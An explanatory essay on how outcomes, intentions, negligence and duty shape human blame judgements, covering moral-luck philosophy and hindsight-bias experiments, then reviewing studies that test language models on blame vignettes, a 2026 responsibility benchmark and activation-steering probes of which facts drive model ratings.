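Someone who judged only by results would blame the misled cook more than the failed poisoner, but judging only by beliefs and aims would reverse that order.

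In 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman published the best-known experiments on how outcomes change blame. In one story, Jenny is on a sculpture course and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the welding will burn it, and whether it does. According to Kupfer et al., how wrong people judged an act to be depended mainly on whether the agent wanted harm and believed it would follow. Whether harm occurred mattered far more to the blame and punishment they assigned than to their judgments of wrongness. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports that when Jenny meant no harm, people gave her substantially more blame and punishment if she burned her partner's hand, but did not rate her act as more wrong. Liane Young and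 Rebecca Saxe (2011) found that people judge a failed attempt to be just as wrong as a successful one.

Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from the act and examine the beliefs and aims behind it, and in the other, they start from the harm and look for someone who caused it. On his account, judgements of wrongness come mainly from the first process, while blame and punishment draw on both.

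Suppose the cook's attempt to poison the guest fails, but the guest falls ill anyway because a friend at the table hands over a peanut biscuit. Cushman found that people gave less blame and punishment for a failed attempt if the harm then happened another way than if no harm happened at all. The cook's aim, act and effect on the guest are the same in both cases, so this finding is hard to explain unless people search for a cause when they assign blame. Once they have found what caused the harm, they seem to lose some interest in the person who tried to cause it.

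Accidents also involve a false belief. Unlike a cook who serves an ordinary dinner, the misled cook makes a guest ill and is wrong about the dish. Young, Shaun Nichols and Saxe (2010) separated the false belief from the bad outcome with stories such as one in which a father leaves his small child beside a bath, believing that the child will stay put. In one version he is right, in another he is wrong and the child drowns, and in a third he is wrong but the child is unharmed. People's judgements depended more on whether the father's belief was false than on whether the outcome was bad. They also thought the father had less reason for his belief when it was false. Some of the extra blame for an accident may therefore be blame for believing something on poor grounds.

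### When the agent's mind matters less

How much beliefs and aims affect blame varies with age. According to Kupfer et al., children of about three often blame accidental and intentional harm equally. By four or five they are less likely to call an accident naughty, but they still choose punishments based on the outcome until about seven. Outcomes affect judgements more again between the ages of about 60 and 90, when people also tend to infer more negligence from an accident.

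Adults judge accidents more harshly while doing another demanding task. They can still tell that the harm was accidental, but they give that fact less weight. The extra task does not change how they judge failed attempts, perhaps because forgiving an accident means overriding a reaction to the harm, and a failed attempt causes no harm. Autistic people are more likely than others to think that accidental and intentional harm deserve the same punishment, but they can judge much as others do when a story makes the agent's intention very clear.

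Blame also depends on who the wrongdoer is. When strong political partisans in the United States learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason, they reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer was from the other side. Kupfer et al. propose that people think about another person's mind when the benefits outweigh the mental effort and social risk. One such benefit would be a more accurate judgement of a relative they will have to deal with again.

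Some of these findings may reflect judgements about carelessness rather than outcomes. Researchers compared judgements in several societies using a story in which a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated stranger in the face. People from Yasawa in Fiji judged accidental harms like this one more severely than failed attempts to harm, and the researchers concluded that Yasawans care more about results than intentions. Nobes and colleagues object that the Yasawans may simply expect people to look where they are going. The two explanations can't be separated using this story because it leaves out how careful the man was.

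### Two careless drivers

Philosophers debated how results affect blame long before most of these experiments. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out the problem of *moral luck* in a pair of 1976 papers. The problem starts from the *control principle* that people are to blame only for what is under their control. This principle explains many ordinary excuses, including the misled cook's.

Suppose two drivers each look at their phone for three seconds on the same road. One hits and kills a child who steps into the road, and the other gets home without incident. The drivers were equally careless, and neither controlled where the child was. The control principle therefore implies that they deserve the same blame, yet most people seem to place more blame on the driver who killed the child. The difference between them is *outcome luck*, the part of a result that depends on factors outside the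 agent's control.

Williams was more interested in how such a driver feels. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called *agent-regret*. Other people will try to talk him out of it, but they would think something was wrong with him if he got over it too easily.

Many philosophers deny that the two careless drivers differ in blameworthiness. Michael Zimmerman argues that the driver who killed the child is to blame for *more things*, the death as well as looking at his phone, but is not *more to blame*. But the same reasoning seems to apply to a third driver, who would have looked at her phone too if its battery hadn't been dead. That was also luck, which suggests that she is as blameworthy as the others. Zimmerman accepts this conclusion, but many people find it absurd to blame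 her for something she never did.

Another response is that people are mistaken about what the driver knew or how carelessly he drove. Outsiders rarely see how someone was driving, and a death is evidence that it was badly. The earlier label example shows how strong such evidence can be. A cook who skips the label has a 0.005 chance of making the guest ill, and a cook who reads it has a 0.0005 chance. If half of all cooks read labels, then after an illness the chance that the cook skipped the label is

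0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0005) = 0.91

If nobody knows what a cook did, it is reasonable to think worse of the cook when a guest falls ill, because the illness is some evidence of carelessness. But in Nagel's problem the two drivers are equally careless by assumption, so the outcome can't show that one was more careless than the other. And a driver who knows exactly how long he looked at his phone will still feel far worse if he has killed someone.

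The remaining option is to accept that luck affects blame. On this view, people answer for what they have done to others as well as for how they behaved, and only one driver has killed someone. This gives up the control principle and makes it hard to explain why bad luck does not make the misled cook somewhat blameworthy too. A defender could reply that bad luck increases blame only for someone who is already at fault, and the misled cook is not. That reply protects the innocent, but it doesn't explain why luck should increase blame for people who are at fault.

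### Do people really blame the unlucky driver more?

All three responses assume that people see a difference between the drivers. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested this in *No luck for moral luck* (2019) by showing people a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side. The vast majority judged the two equally blameworthy. When separate groups each saw only one agent, the outcome did affect judgements of wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. Kneer and Machery traced this effect to negligence, because people who read about a bad outcome thought it had been more probable and so thought the agent more negligent.

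This is a form of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly. In that paper's account, outcome bias makes people assume that someone who caused an accident was careless.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a classic test of outcome bias, in which a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. People rated the decision 1.66 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died, on a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). The operation's risk of death was 8% in the version where it succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating. The stories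 state these risks, so a mistaken view of the odds should not explain the gap.

Hindsight matters particularly for negligence, because courts must assess precautions by what the defendant could have known before the harm. Under Hand's rule, the £15 test kit was not worth buying to prevent £10 of expected harm. Suppose the guest then falls ill, and someone therefore thinks the risk was twice as high as it was. The expected saving now seems to be £20, and the cook who didn't buy the kit seems negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) found this pattern in an experiment about a flood. People who had to decide in advance mostly thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions, but most of those who knew the flood had happened thought it negligent not to have taken them. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges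 assessed a criminal case. Those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence.

### The farmer and the flood

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, used another flood story to trace the effect from one judgement to the next. Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions in the past, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

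In the main comparison, 169 Americans each read one ending and answered six questions. They rated how likely a flood had been, how good Ms Russel's reasons were for expecting no flood, whether she *was* aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she *should have been* aware of one (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. Those who read the ending with a flood gave harsher answers to all six. The flood raised blame by 0.70 standard deviations and punishment by 1.18.

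The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by another rating and how much is direct. People who read about the flood thought Ms Russel had worse reasons for expecting no flood, and this judgement raised blame, partly by making her seem more negligent. After accounting for it, the researchers found no significant direct effect on blame. About two-thirds of the effect on punishment was direct, meaning that people wanted to punish her more because the workers had died, and not only because they thought her more negligent.

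Another 84 people read both endings, each about a different farmer. The effect on blame fell to 0.49 and the effect on punishment to 0.63, while the effects on probability, recklessness and negligence were small or absent. More than 60% blamed the two farmers equally, but only 49% gave them the same punishment.

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most outcome effects are mistakes by people's own standards. If people thought a flood made Ms Russel more negligent, they should still think so when they compare the two farmers. But many people who can see that only the outcome differs still want to punish the unlucky farmer more, so they seem to regard the outcome as relevant to punishment.

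The argument is good but not conclusive. Some people who see both endings may give equal ratings to avoid looking inconsistent. A philosopher could also reply that the problem of moral luck was always about how people react to real drivers and real deaths, and that calmly comparing two vignettes doesn't remove those reactions. Even in this comparison, a sizeable minority did not blame the farmers equally.

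The bias is hard to remove when people see only one outcome, as jurors do. Asking 175 people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome reduced the effects slightly, but not significantly. The most effective method was having an expert state how likely the flood had been.

### The bat and the gun

The flood story varies the outcome but keeps the farmer's precautions the same. Nobes and colleagues also varied carelessness, using an old story about a man, Peter Garmess. He comes home early, hears noises upstairs and knows his wife and daughter are away. He fetches a weapon, sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom and kills the man there. In some versions the man is a burglar, and in others he is the daughter's boyfriend, who had her keys.

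In 1989, Mark Alicke and a colleague first used a story in which a man named Garmess kills either a burglar or an innocent man with a gun. Garmess has the same information about his victim in both versions. The average blame rating on a ten-point scale was 3.61 for killing the burglar and 5.78 for killing the innocent man, and the punishment rating rose from 2.53 to 4.53. In 1992, Enzle and Hawkins gave Garmess a baseball bat in some versions, because people regard keeping and using a bat as less negligent than keeping and using a gun. They found that the victim's identity affected blame only when Garmess used the gun. In 2004, Alicke and other colleagues found that it affected blame with both weapons.

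Nobes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 people, most of them British. This time, the victim's identity mattered more with the bat than with the gun. The researchers suggest that guns are so rare in Britain that people blamed Garmess heavily for using one, whoever he killed. Averaged over both weapons, killing the boyfriend raised punishment by 2.00 points, wrongness by 1.76 and blame by 1.12. Perceived negligence explained nearly all of these increases, including 1.66 of the 2.00 points for punishment. Among people who thought Garmess equally negligent, killing the boyfriend had no significant effect on punishment or wrongness, and it lowered blame by 0.59 points.

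The first experiment was a weak test of whether outcomes matter, because a dead burglar is also a bad outcome. In a second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar dropped what he was stealing and ran off unharmed. The researchers also added a version in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out. The startled intruder falls down the stairs, and if he is the boyfriend, he dies. Average negligence ratings were 6.96 with the gun, 5.06 with the bat and 1.31 without a weapon.

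The next table shows how much each judgement rose for each extra point in people's ratings of how severe the outcome was, and which other ratings mediated the increase.

| | Total | Through negligence | Through causal responsibility | Through intention | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Blame | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Wrongness | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

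More than half of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct. About a fifth of its effect on blame was direct, and that part was not statistically significant. People generally chose a severe punishment only if they thought Garmess was negligent and he had also killed the boyfriend. When he was unarmed, the outcome had no significant effect on any of the ratings, which is close to the view that luck can only magnify an existing fault.

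In an earlier experiment by Nobes and Martin (2022), the outcome strongly affected how people would punish a driver who steered through a pile of leaves. The pile hid either some sticks or two children. Only 3.1% of people would have jailed her if she ran over the sticks, but 79.8% would have jailed her for several months or more if she ran over the children.

A mediation analysis cannot prove which judgement came first. Alicke again argues that the wish to blame comes first and inflates the other ratings, which could produce the same correlations. The unarmed version counts against this, because the boyfriend also dies in it and people still gave Garmess low ratings. But Alicke's group found a slight effect on blame in a similar unarmed version. The second experiment also changed two things at once, since the man who died was innocent and the man who escaped was a burglar. Some of the direct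 effect on punishment may therefore come from sympathy for the victim.

These results agree with Cushman's on punishment but not on blame. Cushman found that blame depended on outcomes much as punishment did, while in the later studies the results for blame were more like those for wrongness. Kneer and Skoczeń note that Cushman asked about "blame", while the later studies asked how "blameworthy" the agent was. The disagreement could be smaller than it looks because the studies asked different questions.

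### The flood story with four language models

Good tests of language models on the four-cell design, which crosses belief with outcome, are hard to find. Almeida and colleagues reran eight experiments on models, but none uses this design, so they do not show whether a model would condemn a failed poisoning as strongly as a successful one. Two of the eight do vary the outcome. They repeat Kneer and Skoczeń's flood experiments on 2023 models.

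In one experiment, each run of a model estimated the risk of a flood, then was told whether the flood had happened and answered the six questions. Among people, the largest effect of the flood in this version was 0.83 standard deviations. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations.

Part of the difference again comes from the models' small spread, with an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people. If the models' effects were measured against the human spread, the smallest would fall from 1.43 to very roughly 0.8, which is no greater than the largest human effect. The largest would fall from 5.97 to very roughly 3.2, which is still several times greater than the largest human effect.

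Gemini Pro is hard to assess because it gave only 28 valid answers in 100 runs, compared with 54 for Llama 2, 77 for Claude 2.1 and 99 for GPT-4. The flood greatly raised Gemini Pro's estimates of the risk but did not significantly change its ratings of recklessness, negligence, blame or punishment. The researchers suspect that it was not answering the questions properly. Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes replied with numbers from 10 to 70 on a scale from 1 to 7, so some of the valid answers had to be corrected.

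Discarding invalid answers can also distort a comparison. Before Llama 2 learned the outcome, its risk estimates differed by 0.60 standard deviations between the runs that ended in a flood and those that ended in a dry season, although every run had read the same text up to that point. This could be chance, or the runs with usable answers after a flood may not have been comparable to those with usable answers after a dry season.

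The other experiment showed each model both outcomes before it answered. In people, seeing both outcomes makes most of the effects small. GPT-4 gave the two farmers statistically indistinguishable ratings for probability, recklessness and negligence, and it put the chance of a flood at 50% for both farmers in all 99 valid runs. But it gave the unlucky farmer much more blame and punishment. Gemini Pro showed no significant difference on any question, but it gave only 27 valid answers.

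Claude 2.1 moved in both directions:

| Effect of the flood on Claude 2.1 (d) | One outcome shown | Both outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reasons for expecting no flood | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

When shown both endings, Claude 2.1 rated the farmers closer together on carelessness but further apart on blame. For Llama 2, showing both endings increased the effect of the ending on every question except the one about the farmer's reasons.

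GPT-4 treated the farmers as equally negligent but still blamed one of them more, so its answers look like those of someone who accepts moral luck. This is puzzling if blame simply follows perceived negligence, as it seems largely to do in people. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 associated deaths with blame and had no reason to suppress the association, whereas a person who has just rated the farmers equally negligent may feel some pressure to blame them equally. The experiment cannot confirm this. The comparison between the two experiments is also imperfect, because the models estimated the risk in advance only in the one-outcome version.

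The correlations with human ratings don't show these differences. When models saw both outcomes, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.96, and Gemini Pro's at 0.95. These correlations are among the highest in the project, but they probably mean little. The standard deviations that Almeida and colleagues report for this experiment suggest that they left the probability questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Almost any answers that used both scales correctly would then correlate highly with people's, because the probability ratings would usually be much larger than the rest.

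### Other tests of hindsight in models

Most of the other evidence also comes from models that companies have since replaced. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier had GPT-4 play 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. GPT-4 called the treatment inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well, although the clinical facts were the same. None of the clinicians' characteristics protected GPT-4 from the biases the researchers tested. An older Gemini model showed a different pattern of biases from both GPT-4 and human doctors.

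*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases. The hindsight scores were positive, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means no bias. Hindsight bias was widespread in the models of that year, not limited to GPT-4. The test measured hindsight bias in general and did not include judgments of how much blame someone deserved.

Research on newer models has concentrated on influences other than outcomes. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first, and whether the model had to give a rating halfway through. They did not vary the severity of the outcome, so the experiment does not test outcome or hindsight bias. The order of the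 evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings and had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-5.2's. Instructions that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove the effects in either model.

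## How cause, intent and duty combine into a judgement of blame

Experiments that change one fact at a time show much more about which facts affect blame than about how people combine them. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) treats these as separate questions. Psychologists mostly agree on which information people use, but disagree about the mental process that turns it into a judgement. Some think that people establish the facts and then assign blame, while others think that people want to blame someone from the start and interpret the facts to fit.

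### The path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe a *path model* in which people establish the facts before they assign blame. People first notice an event that breaks a norm and ask whether anyone caused it. If nobody did, they may feel angry or sad but have no one to blame. If someone did, they ask whether that person did so intentionally. After an intentional harm, they consider the person's reasons. After an unintentional one, they consider whether the person should have prevented it and could have, which includes being able to foresee it.

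Suppose a cook meant to make the allergic guest ill. Blame then depends on why the cook did it, and there is no need to ask whether the cook could have prevented the illness. A cook who acted out of spite had no justification and gets the most blame. If a gunman had threatened to shoot the waiter unless the cook served the peanuts, the cook would have intended the same illness but would get far less blame.

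Suppose the illness was an accident. The guest had mentioned the allergy, so the cook had a duty to check and could have done so by reading the label. People therefore blame the forgetful cook. The misled cook had the same duty but could not have known that the label was wrong, so people assign that cook little or no blame. A diner at the next table who recognised the sauce could also have prevented the illness, but people will blame the diner only if they think a stranger should have spoken up.

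People can settle several of the steps at once. "He forgot his wife's birthday" implies both that the lapse was unintended and that he had a duty to remember. When people need more information, they tend to settle duty before ability, because a person's role is usually easier to establish than what the person knew and could do.

Malle and colleagues argue that people weigh cause, intent and duty because accusing someone does harm, so communities expect an accuser to have grounds. People can call an act wrong without explaining why, but they are expected to be able to say why a person deserves blame. Malle and colleagues think this expectation also constrains the judgements that people keep to themselves. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, develops the point.

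The gambling cook and the indifferent cook are harder to place. The gambling cook did not intend the illness, so people judge that cook by duty and ability, like the forgetful cook. The path model has no separate step for whether the cook noticed the danger, although criminal law uses this to separate recklessness from negligence. The indifferent cook knew that the guest would fall ill but did not aim for that. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues describe, people chose among several descriptions of Knobe's chairman. 86% said that he harmed the environment "knowingly", and only 1% said "intentionally". People therefore seem to recognise something between the two paths. One way to fit this case into the model is to treat *serving the dish* as the intentional act. People then ask about the cook's reason for serving it, and getting dinner out on time does not justify making someone ill.

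The main evidence for the path model comes from experiments on how people gather information. In some, people learned only that something bad had happened and could ask anything before deciding who was to blame. They asked mainly what had caused it. People who already knew that someone had caused it asked mainly whether it was intentional, and people who knew it was intentional asked mainly about reasons. The pattern was looser for unintentional harms, where people asked about prevention but also about background details and other people's involvement. In a second version, the researchers offered pieces of information, and people accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

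Other experiments tested whether people follow separate paths when they judge blame for accidental and intentional harm. People read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most readers take to describe an accident, and rated Eric's blame. They then learned either whether he could have prevented the injury or why he had caused it on purpose. People took longer to revise their rating when the new fact contradicted their assumption about whether the harm was intentional. This was true even when such facts came up more often than the other kind, so surprise does not explain the delay.

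These results are good evidence about the order in which people look for information, but weaker evidence that blame comes last, because someone who had already decided to blame the cook might ask the same questions to build a case. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply co-written by Barbara Spellman, suggests that the process may run in both directions and repeat, in which case blame could also influence people's judgements of what caused the harm.

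In earlier theories, too, people judge the facts before they assign blame. In Kelly Shaver's theory (1985), they move from cause to responsibility, and then to blame if they find no acceptable justification or excuse. Bernard Weiner (1995) gave most weight to whether the person could control the cause of the harm. Malle and colleagues object with the example of Jesse, who mentions at a party that his 80-year-old father is in excellent health. This upsets Gina, whose own father has just died at the same age. Jesse controlled what he said, but he knew nothing about her father and could not have prevented her sadness, so most people would not blame him.

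### When the urge to blame comes first

In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) argues that stage theories such as Shaver's describe how a rational person would assign blame, but that people regularly depart from this ideal. His own model uses similar facts, which he treats as kinds of control: whether people chose their behaviour freely, whether it caused the harm, and whether they wanted and foresaw that harm. But people also react immediately to the event and everyone involved in it. They may dislike the person's motives, or respond to irrelevant things such as race or looks.

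People who react badly to someone at first need less evidence to blame that person, exaggerate how much control the person had, and look for facts that support the verdict they want. Suppose readers learn that the forgetful cook cheats at cards. In Alicke's model, their dislike may lead them to conclude that the cook half remembered the allergy, or that a careful person could hardly have missed the label. Excuses still reduce blame, but often by too little, because blame is the default.

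In an often-cited experiment by Alicke (1992), people thought a speeding driver was more of a cause of his accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. In another experiment, about the homeowner who shoots a man upstairs, people thought the homeowner's two beers and bad mood had contributed more to the shooting if the dead man was his daughter's boyfriend than if he was a dangerous criminal. These causal ratings did not account for how much people blamed the homeowner. Alicke infers that people blamed him because of the outcome and then adjusted the causes to justify it.

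Malle and colleagues reply that a driver with cocaine to hide may well have driven faster or paid less attention, and that nobody asked the participants whether they had assumed this. They also point to versions of the homeowner story that did not identify the dead man. Compared with those versions, learning that he was a criminal reduced blame, but learning that he was innocent typically did not increase it significantly, which is the opposite of what an urge to blame should produce.

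Some of the evidence that Malle and colleagues cite against Alicke is weaker than they suggest. In an experiment by Nadler and McDonnell, oxygen tanks in a man's shed explode and kill a teenager. People blamed the man more if he kept the tanks to give oxygen illegally to the football players he coached than if he stored them for an ordinary business. They blamed him least if his sick daughter needed the oxygen. Malle and colleagues argue that an urge to blame can't explain why the daughter's need reduced blame, but Alicke's model also allows a good impression to reduce blame, by making people exaggerate the excuses.

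The best evidence against Alicke comes from four studies in which people rated someone's blame, learned a new fact and rated it again. They raised their ratings about as readily as they lowered them, whereas an urge to blame should make people quick to raise ratings and slow to lower them. They also ended at the same average as people who had received all the facts at once. But the new facts concerned intention, reasons and whether the person could have prevented the harm. The studies did not give people an irrelevant reason to dislike someone, which is where Alicke expects the most bias.

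Malle and colleagues propose a test that would better separate the theories. If people are drawing sensible conclusions from someone's character, each piece of information should affect only the judgements it bears on. Learning that someone is strong might affect whether people think he caused an injury, and learning that he is caring might affect what they think his motives were. If people simply want to blame someone they dislike, all the judgements should get harsher together, so the cook's cheating at cards should raise ratings of cause, foresight and duty alike. The evidence so far is mixed. In Nadler's studies, information about character changed what people thought was in the agent's mind but not what they thought he had caused, whereas in Alicke's driving study it did change the causal ratings. The same test would work on a language model, because it requires only separate ratings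 and doesn't assume that the model wants anything.

Victims of crime are another difficult case for the path model, because they have usually broken no norm. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models of blame. Alicke can explain victim blaming more easily. He argues that another person's undeserved suffering threatens people's belief that the world is just, which makes them accept very weak evidence that the victim had some control. Malle and colleagues instead cite a study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently thought the attack more preventable, and therefore blamed her more. This describes how focusing on the victim's choices leads to blame, but it does not explain why people focus on those choices.

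### Testing whether models combine the facts as people do

Yu and colleagues drew on Shaver, Weiner and the path model for the benchmark that they published in October 2026. Its 7,639 questions come from two kinds of material. The researchers wrote the stories for 4,776 of them from 11 templates, including a driving test that ends in a collision and a restaurant meal that sets off a companion's food allergy. The other 2,863 come from disputes on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", which a language model rewrote as short, neutral stories. Each story has labels for five facts about the person in question:

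- deliberate action, which is all that Yu and colleagues mean by "intention"
- voluntariness: whether the person acted freely, without coercion, orders or strong pressure
- foreknowledge: whether the person knew what could happen or should have foreseen it
- controllability: whether the person had the practical means to prevent the harm
- obligation: whether the person had a duty to prevent it

The list omits the person's reasons, which largely determine blame for intentional harm in the path model. It also gives the gambling cook and the forgetful cook the same label for foreknowledge, because one suspected the danger and the other should have. The benchmark is therefore better suited to separating accidents from deliberate acts than recklessness from negligence.

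One score counts how often a model's labels for responsibility and blame, which run from "no" to "high", exactly match the experts'. The other is a rank correlation, which measures how closely the model's ordering of the people in a story matches the experts' ordering. Suppose the experts give three people "low", "high" and "medium", and a model gives them "no", "medium" and "low". The model has no exact matches, but its rank correlation is 1, the highest possible, because it puts the three people in the same order.

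Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of exact matches among the 32 models, 58.00%, and the highest rank correlation, 0.627. For blame alone, its figures were 60.0% and 0.702. On average, the models matched the experts' exact labels more often for responsibility than for blame, but their rankings of people were closer to the experts' for blame. Part of the reason may be that the experts received written definitions of the four labels and practised using them, while the models were given only the four words. A model could rank people in the same order as the experts but set a different upper limit for "medium".

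Larger models agreed more with the experts. Among 23 open models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 77% of the variation in exact matches and 81% of the variation in rank correlation. Newer models also did better than older ones of similar size. Scores on blame rose from 33% to 37% to 42% across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested only smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these companies' strongest models may well do better.

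Asking models to reason step by step raised the average score from 40.5% to 43.1%. Telling them to consider the five facts by name raised it only to 41.9%. Having the right facts does not guarantee the right rating. Yu and colleagues wrote a simple program that combined the correct labels for all five facts using a fixed rule based on the theory. It matched the experts on 47% of the blame questions and 34% of the responsibility questions. The average language model, which had to work out the facts from the story, scored 40% and 43%. The rule may be a poor one, but five yes-or-no facts also leave out a lot, such as how strong a duty was or how hard the harm would have been to prevent.

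Many models agreed with the experts more about deliberate acts than about accidents. GPT-5-mini matched 54% of the blame labels when the person had acted deliberately and 33% when the person had not. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, matched 45% and 11%. Grok-4.3, however, did slightly better on acts that were not deliberate. Foreknowledge made a similar difference for GPT-5-mini, which matched 60% of the labels when the person knew or should have known, and 36% otherwise. These scores count only matches, so they don't show whether the models were too harsh or too lenient. The groups of stories also differ in other ways.

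### Supervisors and people under orders

In the benchmark's shelling story, the general lets the platoon leader choose between two buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are inside one of them, but the platoon leader and the soldier who fires do.

On the path model, people would judge the general as they judge the forgetful cook, by whether a commander should have had the buildings checked and could have done so. The platoon leader cannot claim ignorance and had no good reason for the choice, since the other building would have served just as well. The soldier knew as much as the platoon leader but did not choose the target. Yu and colleagues treat an order as making an act less voluntary, but they consider separately whether the person could in practice have prevented the harm. A soldier who could have radioed a warning had some control, even if refusing to fire would have been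 very hard. They do not give the experts' labels for this story. Most people would probably blame the platoon leader most, but they could reasonably disagree about how to rank the general and the soldier.

Some of the other stories concern *vicarious blame*, in which people blame one person for what another did, such as a parent whose child does damage or a supervisor whose intern or graduate student makes a mistake. Malle and colleagues argue that people accept neglect as a kind of cause, as when a dog bites a child in a park because its owner let it run loose. How much people blame a parent then depends on the parent's duty and ability to prevent the harm. Parents have a duty to stop a young child from causing harm, but not to prevent a grown-up child's mistakes at work. In an organisation, a higher position tends to bring a stronger duty and more blame.

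The next table shows the percentage of exact matches in each kind of story for two models and for a program that always gives the most common label.

| | No special tie | Supervisor or parent | Chain of command | Reddit disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3, responsibility | 51.8 | 39.3 | 48.0 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, responsibility | 55.9 | 51.9 | 46.2 | 61.9 |
| Most common label, responsibility | 34.9 | 60.2 | 34.5 | 51.2 |
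| Grok-4.3, blame | 61.5 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, blame | 44.7 | 66.6 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| Most common label, blame | 26.0 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 44.1 |

A simple program that always answered "high" would have beaten all 32 models on responsibility in the supervisor and parent stories. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers scored the program on a sample of the questions, but the gap is large. On blame, GPT-5-mini scored well above Grok-4.3 in the supervisor and parent stories but below it in the chain-of-command stories. Neither a model's overall score nor a good result on ordinary accidents therefore reliably predicts how it will judge a manager, a parent or a subordinate.

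Models were also worse at ranking people in these stories. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 when the people had no special tie, 0.320 in chains of command and 0.231 for supervisors and parents. The experts also found supervisors and parents harder, disagreeing on about 15% of those questions, compared with 9% of the questions about people with no special tie.

### Pushing on a model's internal activity

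To find out which of the five facts affect a model's ratings, Yu and colleagues examined two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B), two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion. Their method has five steps:

1. The model reads a story and reasons about it. Just before it writes its rating, the researchers record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, *z*.
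2. For each of the five facts, they train a linear probe to predict from *z* whether the fact is present. The probe multiplies each number in *z* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For the template stories, they train it on seven types of story and test it on the eighth, so that it can't succeed just by recognising a familiar setting.
3. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity. Facts such as duty and foreknowledge often occur together, so the researchers remove the part of this direction that it shares with the other four probes. They scale what is left to a length of 1 and call it *v*.
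4. They push the activity along that direction, replacing *z* with *z* + 8*v* or *z* − 8*v*, and let the model write its rating.
5. They check whether adding the fact raises the rating and removing it lowers the rating, as the theory predicts.

Suppose a model gives the forgetful cook "medium" blame. The question counts as a failure unless pushing towards "has a duty" raises the rating to "high" and pushing the other way lowers it to "low" or "no". When the rating is already "high" or "no", the researchers push only in the direction in which it can still change.

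The test compared each new rating with three others: the model's original rating, the rating after an equally strong push in a random direction, and the rating after a push based on a probe trained on shuffled labels. A fact passed at a given layer only if significantly more than half of the questions succeeded in all three comparisons. Pushing the activations is more targeted than swapping a whole layer's activations, as the experiment on the Knobe effect did.

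With five facts, five models and two ratings (responsibility and blame), there were 50 tests at each depth. Six passed at 20% of the network's depth, 33 at 60%, and nine at the final layer. Deliberate action and obligation passed in all five models, for both ratings, at 60% and 80% depth. The other three facts passed only 13 of their 30 tests at 60% depth.

Voluntariness passed the test at some middle layer in every model. Foreknowledge passed for both blame and responsibility ratings in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models. This is odd, because what someone could foresee should matter at least as much to blame as to responsibility. Controllability passed least often, at isolated layers. A failed test does not prove that a fact has no effect on a model's ratings, since a different layer, a stronger intervention or a less strict standard might have revealed one.

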